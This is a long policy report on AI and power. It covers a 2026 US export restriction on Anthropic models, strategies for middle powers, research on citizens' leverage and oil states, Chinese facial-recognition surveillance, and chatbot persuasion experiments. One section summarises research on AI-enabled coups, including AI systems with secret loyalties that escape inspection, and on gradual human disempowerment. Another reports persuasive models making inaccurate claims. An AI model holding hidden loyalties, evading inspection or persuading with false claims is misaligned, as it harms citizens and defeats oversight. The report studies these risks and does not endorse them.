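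On 18 June four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, asked Lutnick for the order's legal and factual basis. In their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the "Claude Mythos 5"* (2026), from the office of Rep. Liccardo, they also asked whether unrestricted open-weight models had the same capability. The company Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June.

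#### How allies reacted

Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, blamed overreliance on certain models and said, "It is never a good idea to have one option," according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026). The European Union had already launched a plan that month to depend less on foreign technology companies, and the order strengthened the case for it. In *Dependence Day?* (2026), the French AI and Digital Council, an official advisory body, called the order a "kill switch" made real. It also recalled that the software company Adobe suspended its services in Venezuela in October 2019 after an earlier order from Trump.

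France's president, Emmanuel Macron, sought to regain access to the best AI models. At the G7 summit in Evian on 17 June, he led talks on supplying them to "trusted partners", according to Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump's Ban on Anthropic's AI Models* (2026).

#### The second restriction and the reversal

Before the first dispute was over, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the release of its next model, GPT-5.6. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before launch. On 26 June OpenAI released the model to about 20 government-approved partners, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI releases its most powerful AI model to just 20 partners* (2026). The government had requested the limit rather than ordered it, and the limit excluded most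 Americans as well as foreigners. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026) objected to making such a process the long-term default because it kept the best tools from users, including cyber defenders and partners abroad.

Also on 26 June, the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the export controls on both Anthropic models on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Anthropic had added a filter that blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99 per cent of cases and had promised the government earlier access to some future models. OpenAI made GPT-5.6 generally available on 9 July. A White House official denied that the company had needed permission, pointing out that an executive order of 2 June ruled out mandatory licensing, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

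Even after the reversal, Commerce kept the power to withdraw access again. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) describes the EU still negotiating for access to Mythos in early July, while insisting that its laws were "not up for negotiation". Yet in the last week of June, while the order was still in force, the EU and several European governments had joined Pax Silica, an American-led effort to secure supplies of chips and minerals for AI. They resented depending on the United States but still saw cooperation as their best option.

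In October the Trump administration had a new framework for frontier models but had not published it. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) notes that outsiders could not tell whether the framework stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

#### How much leverage did it show?

The US government showed that it could cut off a model within hours. But it made no public demand of any foreign government, so nobody learned whether one would have given in. The loss was also bearable because Anthropic's older models kept working, other American companies kept selling theirs, and most users had relied on Fable 5 for only three days. A cut-off would do much more harm if hospitals, banks and ministries had relied on the model for years.

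The order also hurt the United States, because it took a product away from American customers and gave foreign buyers a reason to look for other suppliers. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, told Axios that Chinese open-weight models would be an attractive back-up for some uses, but that no country was close enough in chips or data centres to make Washington reconsider.

Ferguson, Klaassen and Schmidt wrote of "AI empires" in Foreign Affairs that October. The comparison with empire fits best if a supplier can use access to AI to control what other countries do in unrelated matters, such as trade or defence. The events of June showed that the means exist, but did not test whether such control would work.

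### Four futures for a middle power

A middle power is a country with real economic or diplomatic weight that is neither the United States nor China. Winter-Levy (2026), in *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, an article written with two Carnegie colleagues, argues that such a country's best strategy depends on two things. One is how fast frontier AI improves. The other is the "frontier premium", the gap between the best systems and open or otherwise cheap ones. Together they give four scenarios:

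| | Small gap | Large gap |
|---|---|---|
| **Slow progress** | Adopt for Advantage | Tiered Access |
| **Fast progress** | Transform or Die | Chokepoint World |

France, for example, has Mistral, one of the few European companies that train large models, and enough nuclear power to export electricity. But it doesn't control any part of the AI supply chain that other countries can't do without.

If AI progress is slow and the gap with the leading models is small, French companies can get nearly everything they need from Mistral or from free models. Ding's work on earlier industrial revolutions suggests that money spent trying to match the leading models would then do more good if it went to training engineers and reorganising firms.

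If progress were fast and the gap small, France could still obtain good AI, but so could all its competitors. Its main risk would be that its companies, labour laws and public services changed too slowly. Spare electricity would become more valuable, because a country that used AI everywhere would need many data centres to run it.

If progress is slow but the gap is large, countries would negotiate over access. Macron's "trusted partners" proposal suits this scenario. French hospitals and cyber defenders would want a guaranteed place on the American list, and France would have some time to prepare for losing it.

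France would fare worst if AI progressed fast and the gap was large. Winter-Levy and his co-authors expect that the United States would then be both able and motivated to keep the best systems to itself. Mistral would fall far behind, and France would need something to bargain with. Europe's strongest leverage is ASML, but the Dutch government issues the licences, and ASML needs American parts. Stopping ASML's deliveries would also take effect slowly, because chip factories could keep using the machines they already had, whereas the United States switched off Fable 5 in an evening.

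France may face more than one of these situations at once, because cheap models lag much further behind the best ones in hacking than in office work. It could sensibly use open-weight models for its tax forms and still negotiate hard for access to the best cyber defence.

The Carnegie paper recommends looking for leverage at chokepoints because it helps in almost every scenario, and most of all in the dangerous ones. Its example is Taiwan, which invested in chips in the early 1980s. The example also shows that this takes a long time, so a country that starts now may not have a chokepoint for decades, if ever.

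### Building, borrowing and pooling

The most direct response to dependence is AI sovereignty, which Clancy and Naugle define as the extent to which a nation independently controls its AI. They propose measuring it partly as the share of a country's computing power that comes from its own sources. A country that owns 2 units of compute and rents 8 from abroad scores 2 ÷ 10, or 20 per cent, on this measure. If it rents another 8, it can do much more with AI, but its score falls to 2 ÷ 18, or 11 per cent. A government that maximised this score could make its country independent but limit what it can do with AI.

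A national model, such as a French or Korean one, gives a country a fallback if it loses access to Claude, but its developers probably still depend on foreign companies for hardware, training it on Nvidia chips that TSMC made with ASML's machines. The model also has to be good enough that people use it before an emergency. If it can keep essential services running, it may be worth paying for as insurance, even if it never competes with the most capable models.

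Chinese open-weight models are much cheaper insurance for a country that relies on American AI, since neither Beijing nor Washington can switch off a downloaded copy. But China could stop publishing new versions, and users may worry about censored answers or hidden flaws. The country would also still depend on American chips to run the model.

Middle powers could also build AI together. Countries other than the United States and China have received about 18 per cent of new AI compute since 2022. That is more than China's share, and Chinese companies have stayed within months of the frontier. But American cloud companies operate some of the data centres that house this compute, and the countries would have to agree on who paid, where to build and who could use the result in a crisis.

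For now, governments have found it easier to cooperate on supplies than on a shared model. In November 2026 the United States and eight partners agreed to protect AI technologies and supply networks from risks involving China, according to EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord* (2026). The agreement may make the partners' supplies safer, but it does not protect them from decisions by the US government.

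China promotes a rival forum, the Shanghai-based World AI Cooperation Organization, which Li Qiang proposed in July 2025. It appeals most to poorer countries, because they have little hope of a place on an American list of trusted partners and China has offered to share its experience and technology with them. China can easily share models and training but has much less to offer in advanced chips, which its own companies cannot get enough of.

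## What happens when rulers need citizens less

Governments depend on their own citizens as well as on foreign suppliers. Citizens do the work, pay the taxes, serve in the army and the police, and mostly obey the law without anyone forcing them. Like chip makers, they have leverage because the government has no good substitute for them. If AI became that substitute, a ruler would have much less reason to care what citizens want. This argument is the best developed one for the regime claim, which holds that AI favours one kind of government, usually dictatorship.

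### What a state gets from its people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that voting is only the visible part of people's control over the state, and that the rest comes from the state's need for them. A government funded by taxes gains when its people are educated and well paid. An army drawn from the population is hard to use against that population. Even a dictator needs people to staff the secret police, and any of them may delay or refuse an order.

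AI could take over all of these roles. If it did most of the work, most tax revenue would come from the companies that owned or used it. Armed drones and automated surveillance could replace many soldiers and police officers, and software could do the paperwork of civil servants who might otherwise go on strike.

A state could do without its workers only if AI and robots ran nearly the whole economy. It could put down a revolt with far less automation, as long as it replaced enough of the people who carry weapons. Citizens might therefore lose the power to rebel while most of them still had jobs. They would keep some leverage, because a general strike would still hurt the state.

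### Three accounts of how people could lose power

In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) say they think states and companies look after ordinary people because people bring in money and can threaten a ruler's hold on power through votes or revolt. Schools, roads and honest courts pay for themselves while citizens produce the revenue, but once AI produces it, a government would get a better return from data centres. Drago and Laine answer the common objection that parents will always want human teachers by arguing that this demand won't protect schools if nobody with money has a reason to fund them.

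They expect companies to automate from the bottom up. Firms would first stop hiring junior staff, then lay off the ones they had, then start laying off managers. Firms that held back would lose business to competitors that automated.

Kulveit and colleagues describe how people could lose power to AI without anyone intending it. Companies, governments and the makers of films, news and books each hand more tasks to AI because rivals who do so get ahead. The state can normally restrain companies, but companies enriched by AI can use their money to influence the state. People might stay prosperous and still lose their say over what happens, which the paper calls relative disempowerment. In the worst case, absolute disempowerment, AI systems outcompete people for land and energy until many cannot afford necessities. All this could happen even if every AI system did exactly what its user asked.

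In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, who wrote the essay on outgrowing the world, and his co-authors Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examine a much faster danger. A coup normally takes the help of many people. With advanced AI, a head of state, a few generals or the leaders of an AI company might manage without them. The three authors identify these risk factors:

- AI systems that are loyal to particular leaders
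- AI systems with secret loyalties that inspectors fail to detect
- exclusive access for a few people to the most powerful capabilities

In an interview with Gultasli, *Superintelligent AI Could Be Used to Undermine Democracy or Entrench Authoritarian Power* (2026), Davidson explained why loyalty matters. If a president ordered mass surveillance of doubtful legality, officials would question the order and delay it, but an AI workforce trained to obey would carry it out.

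The three accounts differ on who ends up in charge. Drago and Laine expect power to go to the states and companies that collect the income from AI, while Davidson and his co-authors fear a small group of plotters will take it. Kulveit and colleagues think it possible that no human would be in control. The remedies differ too, since strict checks on who commands AI might prevent a coup but do nothing about a government that stays within the law and gradually stops responding to its citizens.

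### Did fear of revolt win people the vote?

All three accounts assume that ordinary people owe much of their political power to the trouble they could cause. The economists Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) made the best-known case for this in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise*. They asked why the rich men who ran nineteenth-century Europe gave the vote to people who would then tax them. They answer that the rich feared revolution, and that a promise to share their wealth would not have been believable.

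Their model has a poor majority, a rich minority and a chance that revolt is possible in any given year. Suppose, for illustration, that four-fifths of the people are poor and earn 10 a year each, while the rich earn 60, so the average is 20. The highest workable tax rate is 40 per cent, because above that people would move their work to where it can't be taxed. A revolution destroys half of the economy and lets the poor share the rest. Income is worth 10 per cent less for each year it is delayed.

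If the poor have the vote, they set the tax at 40 per cent and share the proceeds equally among everyone, so each poor person gets 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 20 = 14 a year. If they revolt, each gets 0.5 × 20 ÷ 0.8 = 12.5. The rich could instead keep power and pay the same handouts only in years when revolt is possible. If the chance of such a year is q, this arrangement is worth a steady yearly income of 14 − 0.9 × (1 − q) × 4 to a poor person.

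| What the poor get | Worth per year |
|---|---|
| Nothing beyond their own earnings | 10 |
| Handouts, if revolt is possible in 1 year out of 10 | 10.8 |
| A revolution | 12.5 |
| Handouts, if revolt is possible in 8 years out of 10 | 13.3 |
| The vote | 14 |

When the poor can rarely revolt, they know that handouts will stop once the danger passes, so handouts are worth less to them than a revolution. The rich then have to give them the vote, which is harder to take back. Handouts are enough when the poor can nearly always revolt, because the payments will continue. Acemoglu and Robinson use this to explain why Germany, which had the strongest socialist party of the time, got a welfare state first and full democracy only in 1919.

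In this example, AI would affect the threat of revolution in two opposite ways. If automated police meant that rebels could save only a third of the economy instead of half, a revolution would be worth 8.3, less than the poor already earn, so the rich would not need to offer them anything. But if automation also cut the earnings of the poor to 2 while total output stayed the same, they would do better to revolt unless it destroyed more than 92 per cent of the economy. They would have so little to lose that AI would have to make rebellion almost hopeless to end their leverage.

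*Why did the West Extend the Franchise? A Correction* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2018) amended the original paper, whose general argument therefore deserves more confidence than its exact conditions. History gives the general argument a good deal of support. Earl Grey told Parliament in 1831 that he was proposing reform "to prevent the necessity of revolution". Riots in Hyde Park in 1866 preceded the next big reform, which raised the British electorate from 1.4 million to 2.52 million.

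But politicians who want a reform have reason to exaggerate the danger of refusing it. Aidt and Jensen (2011), in *Workers of the World, Unite!*, therefore measured fear using events outside a country's own politics. They recorded revolutionary events across Europe between 1820 and 1938 and tested whether a revolution in one country led others to widen the vote. In 12 western European countries, one more revolution abroad raised the share of people who could vote by just under 2 percentage points at first. The effect of a single event fades in their model, but if the extra threat continued year after year, the share would rise by about 33 points in the long run. In a separate test, one extra event more than doubled the odds of a major reform that year.

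Rising incomes, education and the growth of cities explained much less. But a foreign revolution could have spread democratic ideas as well as fear, and the two are hard to separate, even though Aidt and Jensen allowed for changes that affected all the countries at once.

Two studies of Britain's 1832 reform show that riots, peaceful campaigning and politicians' self-interest mattered too. In *Democratization under the threat of revolution*, Aidt and Franck counted the farm workers' riots of 1830–31 within 10 kilometres of each of 244 English constituencies and found that nearby riots moved voters towards candidates who favoured reform. Their 2019 paper, *What motivates an oligarchic elite to democratize*, examined how members of Parliament voted in March 1831. It found that peaceful campaigning played an important part, as did self-interest, since some members came from counties that would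 gain seats. Violence in towns had some influence on members' votes, but violence in the countryside did not.

Democratic Audit's *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation* cites Denmark, Luxembourg, Belgium and the Netherlands, which all reformed after revolutions elsewhere in 1848. It also acknowledges that many large demonstrations have produced no obvious reform.

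This evidence is about how people gained the vote, whereas the worry about AI is that they could lose it or find that it no longer counts for much. Acemoglu and Robinson assume that the vote is permanent once granted, because parties form and make it hard to take away. But France gave all men the vote after the revolution of 1848, took it from 2.8 million of them in 1850, and had a coup the next year. French democracy was very new, though, and most of today's democracies have had much longer to build parties, courts and habits that would resist such a reversal.

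### Mass armies and taxes on the rich

Citizens may also have gained bargaining power as soldiers. In *The Conscription of Wealth*, Scheve and Stasavage (2010) argue that mass warfare led to demands that the rich pay more tax, on the grounds that a state that conscripts the poor to fight should also conscript the wealth of the rich. Scheve says in the Freeman Spogli Institute's *Higher taxes for the rich driven by mass mobilizations, changing beliefs* that no country's top income tax rate was above 10 per cent before 1914. According to New Rambler Review's *Taxation as Compensation*, the average top rate in the advanced economies that mobilised for the First World War rose from 4 per cent in 1913 to 63 per cent in 1920. Scheve and Stasavage found little evidence that either democracy or high inequality had led countries to tax the rich.

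The obvious alternative explanation is that governments needed the money. In *The Costs of War*, Tchaouchev (2025) controlled for this by comparing places within one country, which all faced the same war debt. He mapped the home addresses of 839,626 British war dead and estimated the share of conscripts from each of 509 constituencies who had died. Each additional percentage point in this death rate was associated with a 0.47-point higher vote share for left-wing parties in the elections from 1918 to 1935.

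He also examined 424 parliamentary votes on taxes. Members from places with heavier losses were more likely to vote for taxing the rich, and the effect was largest among Conservatives, whose party traditionally opposed such taxes. Tchaouchev does not rule out that the need for money also mattered. Sacrifice does not always help the left or democracy, and he cites research which found that heavier local losses in Germany were associated with more votes for the extreme right.

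The evidence that war extended voting rights is weaker. Britain gave the vote to nearly all men and many women in 1918, but Aidt and Jensen's estimate of the First World War's effect went from negative to positive when they changed how they accounted for shocks common to all countries.

Technology ended the age of mass armies long before AI. In a study of thirteen great powers from 1600 to 2000, Scheve and Stasavage, with Massimiliano Onorato, found that railways made huge armies possible and that precise long-range weapons later made them less useful. The United States ended conscription in 1973, and many European countries did so after the Cold War. Taxes on the rich fell from their wartime heights, and Scheve does not expect them to rise that high again in an age of drones and professional soldiers. But the end of conscription did not lead these countries to take away anyone's vote, which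 suggests that military service is not essential to citizens' power.

This counts against any simple version of the bargaining argument. Its supporters can reasonably reply that these states still needed their citizens to work and pay taxes, so citizens lost only one source of leverage. But then there is no historical example of citizens losing every source of leverage within a short time, which AI might cause.

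### What oil did to democracy

Oil states are a closer example of rulers needing citizens less. A rentier state lives mainly on income from a resource instead of taxing its people's work, so it can prosper even when they don't. Such countries tend to have slower growth, worse government or less democracy than others, a pattern called the "resource curse". Drago and Laine named their "intelligence curse" after it because they expect governments to collect money from AI companies much as some now collect it from oil wells.

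Research by Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog allows a comparison between Oman and Equatorial Guinea. Both countries earned slightly over $8,000 per person each year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and both had kept the same autocrat since the 1970s. In Oman, deaths of young children fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea they fell only from 263 to 109, and the president's circle kept most of the money.

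Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers share oil money when they fear revolt. This fits Acemoglu and Robinson's model, in which rulers who face a lasting threat of revolt provide welfare instead of extending the vote, as in Oman, where people got hospitals but not democracy. Drago and Laine do not find this reassuring, because a ruler with AI might have much less reason to fear a revolt.

Researchers have long disagreed about whether oil generally harms democracy. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), the political scientist Michael Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those relying more on oil exports were less democratic, even allowing for income and other differences. He suggested that oil lets rulers keep taxes low, buy support and pay for repression, and that it brings wealth without the changes in work and education that helped people to organise elsewhere.

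Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo objected in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011) that comparing countries in this way confuses the effect of oil with the effects of other differences between them. Saudi Arabia was not a democracy before it found oil, so its present government is weak evidence that oil made it authoritarian. They followed countries over long periods, some from as early as 1800, and asked whether each became less democratic as its resource income rose. In general they found no such effect, and in some tests higher resource income was associated with slightly more democracy.

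Ross and Jørgen Andersen replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014). They reanalysed Haber and Menaldo's data and found that oil did hinder democracy, but only from about 1980. Foreign companies had kept much of the profit until the 1970s, when governments nationalised their oil industries and began collecting the money themselves. If this is right, a valuable resource does political damage mainly when rulers control the income. The political effects of AI would then depend heavily on whether the profits went to the government, to companies or to a foreign country.

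Norway shows that a democracy can handle a huge resource income well. Its oil fund holds more than $300,000 per citizen, and it remains one of the most democratic countries in the world. Drago and Laine point out that Norway had a stable democracy and an honest civil service before it found oil. They also cite research by Tania Masi and Roberto Ricciuti, who found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those with fairly strong democracies did not. This is encouraging for established democracies but rather discouraging for people hoping for change under a dictatorship.

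Even so, Norway taxes its workers heavily and needs them to run everything outside the oil industry. Its oil money adds to what the state gets from citizens, while advanced AI might replace what citizens provide. Drago and Laine add that an oil state has a reason to develop other industries before its oil runs out, and that AI won't run out.

### Could citizens secure their position in advance?

Citizens of democracies who see this coming could vote for a share of the income from AI while they still have leverage. They could tax AI companies, put the proceeds into a public fund and pay everyone a dividend. Kulveit and colleagues answer that this shifts the burden onto the state. Citizens who once funded the government would come to depend on it for income, which would give the government leverage over them.

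Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from oil since 1982. In 2016 the governor cut it by about half to help close a budget gap, even though Alaskans can vote their governor out. A ruler who did not need votes could stop such payments altogether. In Acemoglu and Robinson's terms, a dividend is a handout unless the people who receive it keep the power to defend it. Owning shares directly would be somewhat safer, but owners would still need courts to protect them from the government.

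Drago and Laine also fear that a country that paid generous dividends would fall behind rivals that put the money into more AI. That seems exaggerated, since a rich enough country could do both, and many states today spend heavily on pensioners without losing their independence. Drago and Laine would prefer to build AI that makes workers more productive, and later to give everyone some control over AI, so that people keep their bargaining power. But a company that can save money by replacing workers has little reason to choose tools that only help them.

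Competition among the owners of AI might also protect citizens. If several companies, parties and branches of government each had powerful systems, none could easily seize control, and some might seek public support against the others. Similarly, one rival explanation for the widening of the vote is that elite factions brought in new voters to strengthen their own side. Such competition is a good defence against a coup but a weaker one against gradual disempowerment, because it also pushes each company and government to replace people with AI.

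AI systems could also obey the law instead of whoever gives them orders. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want AI developers and governments to set rules against helping with coups, inspect systems for secret loyalties and share powerful capabilities among several institutions. A machine that reliably refused illegal orders might protect a constitution better than soldiers do, since soldiers have often taken part in coups. But a leader might secretly have the machines retrained, and their obedience to the law is no protection when a government changes the law first. Such obedience would also make little difference in a dictatorship, where the law may already permit what citizens most fear.

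Davidson also sees ways AI could strengthen democracy, for example by advising officials and speeding up negotiations between governments. Whether citizens benefit would depend on who controls those systems.

*Why do we need social singularity* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios for assuming that AI will keep advancing without interruption while people lose their influence. Mass unemployment could lead to riots or a political movement that halts AI progress. To stop it, people would have to act while strikes and votes could still hurt a government. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that they would, partly because each step towards automation would bring real benefits, such as less crime and better public services.

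### Labour's share of income

Labour's share of income, the part of an economy's output paid to people for their work, is the most direct economic measure of how much a country needs its workers. Kulveit and colleagues note that in the United States it has stayed near 60 per cent for over a century, through electrification and the spread of computers. If AI replaced most workers, it would fall towards zero.

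Workers' share of US income is now low by historical standards. In the third quarter of 2026, employees' pay and benefits made up 49.6 per cent of all US income from production, according to the International Business Times story *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026). If the rest of the year is similar, 2026 will be the first year since 1929 with a share under 50 per cent. This figure leaves out what self-employed people earn from their work, so comparing it with the 60 per cent would greatly exaggerate the fall.

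It is too early to blame AI. Labour's share in the United States had already fallen markedly in the 2000s, long before ChatGPT, and economists still disagree about how much of that fall came from foreign competition, weaker unions, earlier automation or the growth of a few very profitable companies. The Federal Reserve staff who studied the AI boom found little sign of an effect on overall productivity by mid-2026, which would be odd if AI were already doing much of the country's work. Profits can also rise for a few quarters for reasons unrelated to technology.

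A stable share would not refute the argument either, because workers could look secure until late in the process of automation. In a simplified scenario from Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise for years as AI makes the remaining human tasks more valuable, then collapse shortly before automation is complete.

A government may keep listening to workers even as their share of income falls, so the political part of the argument needs different evidence. Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. In 2022, taxes on companies supplied 11.5 per cent of revenue in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Oil supplies about 30 per cent of the Norwegian government's revenue and about 75 per cent of Saudi Arabia's.

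## Surveillance, repression and political persuasion

AI may help a government control or persuade its citizens long before the government can do without them. Researchers have measured both effects. The best evidence on control comes from facial recognition in China, and the best evidence on persuasion from experiments with chatbots.

### Facial recognition and protest in China

In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Beraja, Kao and colleagues asked whether AI helps an authoritarian government keep control, and whether the government's purchases help AI companies in return. They collected 9,267 reports of protests, demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020 from GDELT, a database of events extracted from the news by software. They also searched almost three million government contracts and found 28,023 between facial recognition companies and the police or other security agencies. In one of these,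 from 2018, a city police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a system covering at least 30 million people.

Local governments bought more facial recognition after unrest. When unrest in a prefecture (usually a city and the area around it) rose by one standard deviation, a measure of how much it normally varies, purchases rose by 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. Purchases had hardly risen before the unrest, which suggests that the police were reacting to it. A year after buying AI, police departments were hiring fewer people, and a larger share of the new recruits worked at desks instead of on patrol.

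It was harder to find out whether the technology worked, because places with more unrest buy more of it, and a simple comparison could make it look as if facial recognition caused protests. Beraja and colleagues got around this by using the weather, which affects whether people protest but is outside the police's control. They took 18 weather measurements, such as rain, thunder and wind, and used an algorithm to pick the combinations that best predicted local unrest, taking into account whether there was unrest elsewhere in China that day. Then they tested whether weather that usually leads to protests had less effect where the police already had more facial recognition.

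Protest-friendly weather raised unrest less where police had more AI. In a prefecture with an average amount of police AI, a one-standard-deviation rise in such weather raised unrest by 0.92 standard deviations. Where the amount of AI was one standard deviation higher, the same change in weather raised unrest by 0.69, about a quarter less. Facial recognition and cameras together reduced the effect of the weather by at least half, while cameras alone made no clear difference. AI bought by public bodies such as hospitals and schools did not reduce the effect either, which makes it less likely that the result arose simply because well-run cities had both more technology and fewer protests.

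The estimate is imprecise, and in the main version the true reduction could be anything from almost nothing to about half. Unlike the weather, the amount of AI was not random, so prefectures with more of it might have differed in other ways. And since GDELT relies on the news, police who became better at hiding protests would appear to have prevented them. Beraja and colleagues got similar results for protests, demands and threats, which censors would probably treat differently, so censorship is unlikely to explain the whole effect.

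The companies gained too. A first security contract from a prefecture with recent unrest led a company to produce about ten more software products within two years, an increase of 49 per cent. About half of the extra products were for commercial customers. The contracts brought in money and could also give companies access to government data, such as video from street cameras, for training their systems. Companies that won such a contract became three times as likely to start exporting.

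Beraja and colleagues call the result an "AI-tocracy", in which AI strengthens the regime and the regime, seeking control, pays for better AI. Their findings are evidence against the old idea that dictatorships are bound to fall behind in advanced technology because they stifle inventors. The researchers do not argue, however, that China owes its stability mainly to AI, or its AI industry mainly to repression.

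### Selling surveillance abroad

Chinese companies also sell surveillance AI to other governments. In *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2025) found 1,636 international deals between 2008 and 2021, of which China made 250 and the United States 215. Compared with its exports of other advanced technology, China was about 22 percentage points more likely to sell surveillance AI to an autocracy or weak democracy than to a mature democracy, while American exports showed no such pattern.

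Autocracies and weak democracies were also more likely to buy Chinese surveillance AI in years of unrest. When unrest was one standard deviation higher, the chance of a purchase that year was 7 to 10 percentage points higher. They also bought more Chinese weapons in those years, but no more of China's other advanced technology. Mature democracies did not buy more Chinese surveillance AI in years of unrest.

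Among autocracies and weak democracies, those that bought more Chinese surveillance AI during unrest later had less free and fair elections. Beraja and colleagues think it more likely that governments seeking tighter control bought the systems and weakened elections as part of the same effort than that the AI caused the decline. Purchases from the United States were associated with a similar decline, although that estimate is less certain. The buyer's intentions may therefore matter more than the seller's nationality. In mature democracies, elections did not get worse after governments bought Chinese systems.

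They also found that only 1 of the 21 countries that bought the most Chinese AI during unrest became a full democracy, compared with 5 of the 23 that bought less. But chance alone would produce a gap at least this big in the same direction about 11 per cent of the time.

### What language models could add

The data in both studies end by 2021, before ChatGPT was released. The systems they cover can pick out a face in a crowd but cannot detect from a private message that its author is planning a strike.

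People working for the Chinese state have begun to use language models to monitor political speech online. In February 2025 OpenAI reported that it had closed accounts whose users were working on a tool to watch social media for protests in Western countries and report them to Chinese security services. A month later the news site TechCrunch described a leaked Chinese collection of 133,000 texts, apparently meant for a language model that would flag politically sensitive posts. The texts included complaints about rural poverty and corrupt police officers.

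Neither case shows that such tools reduce protest, and no study of them is comparable to the work on facial recognition. But the change in police hiring is a reason to expect a larger effect. Police still needed desk staff to interpret what facial recognition found, and a language model could do much of that work. It could also read everything a suspect wrote, while a human censor would have time for only a sample.

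### How far chatbots move opinions

Two teams with some members in common published large experiments on political persuasion in December 2025. The larger study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), appeared in *Science*. In it, 76,977 British adults each talked with one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average, and participants rated their agreement with a statement, such as a proposed policy, before and after. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

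The most persuasive model, a version of GPT-4o from March 2025, moved people's views by almost 12 percentage points compared with the control group. A conversation with GPT-4o was about 40 per cent more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same model. After a month, between 36 and 42 per cent of the effect remained.

The other study, *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025), appeared in *Nature* and dealt with real elections. More than 2,300 Americans discussed the 2024 presidential election with a model that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The model had instructions to stay polite, use facts and fit its arguments to each person's stated preferences, according to the commentary *AI chatbots can persuade voters* by Vargiu and Nai. People rated the candidates from 0 to 100 before and after exchanging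 three rounds of messages with the model.

Their ratings moved by a couple of points. David Rand, a senior author on both papers, told Scientific American that this was "not a huge effect" but was substantially bigger than expected from campaign advertisements. The effects were larger among about 1,500 people in Canada and 2,100 in Poland, where the models moved opposition voters by around 10 points. About a third of the shift remained weeks later, according to PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters*.

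The difference between countries matters for judging the danger. By late 2024 most Americans had heard about Trump for years, so a few chatbot messages could add little. Chatbots probably have the most influence when voters know less about what they are voting on, such as a technical policy or a local election.

### Against human experts

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested whether newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, could out-persuade skilled human campaigners, who may be harder to beat than an advertisement. The human opponents included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, and professional canvassers who had typically held about 10,000 conversations. The debaters chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid time to prepare and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. All conversations took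 place by text, and the people being persuaded did not know whether they were talking to a human or an AI.

| Persuader | Average shift in views, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI limited to human speed and message length | about 10 |
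| AI without those limits | about 13 to 14 |

The coaching gave 43 of the debaters eight hours with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. They wrote longer messages afterwards, but the improvement was too small to rule out chance.

The canvassers also competed with Claude Opus 4.6 at raising money for Save the Children, a charity their company had worked for. Participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a neutral conversation, the canvassers raised about 7 pence more per person and Claude raised about 21 pence more. This shows that AI can change what people do with their own money, though persuading someone to vote for a different party may be harder than persuading them to donate a few pence.

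Most of the effect had faded when the researchers contacted people again five to ten months after the political conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. The effect on donations had also disappeared after about four and a half months.

### Why they persuade, and what happens to the truth

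In the British experiments, giving the AI information about the user added less than half a percentage point to its persuasive effect on average, though many people fear that AI will persuade by learning each voter's weaknesses. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, also found that tailored messages were not clearly better than a generic one. Their interactive messages did no better either, which conflicts with the advantage that Hackenburg and colleagues found for conversation. The British experiments were far larger than most earlier ones, so they could detect smaller differences.

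The quantity of information mattered more. When Hackenburg and colleagues told models to concentrate on facts and evidence, the models moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when told only to be as persuasive as possible. Each additional checkable claim was associated with a further 0.3 points. The contest with human experts supports this. The AI's replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37 and lost its advantage over the coached debaters.

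Models that made more claims also got more of them wrong. Overall, 81 per cent of the claims in the British experiments were accurate. But when the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to concentrate on information, the accurate share of its claims fell from 78 to 62 per cent. In the most persuasive combinations of model, instructions and training, almost 30 per cent of the claims were inaccurate.

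Lying does not seem to make the models more persuasive. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make up information, it became no more persuasive. A more likely explanation for the models' errors is that a model pushed to produce a great many facts gets more of them wrong. This suggests that developers could make models more accurate without making them much less persuasive.

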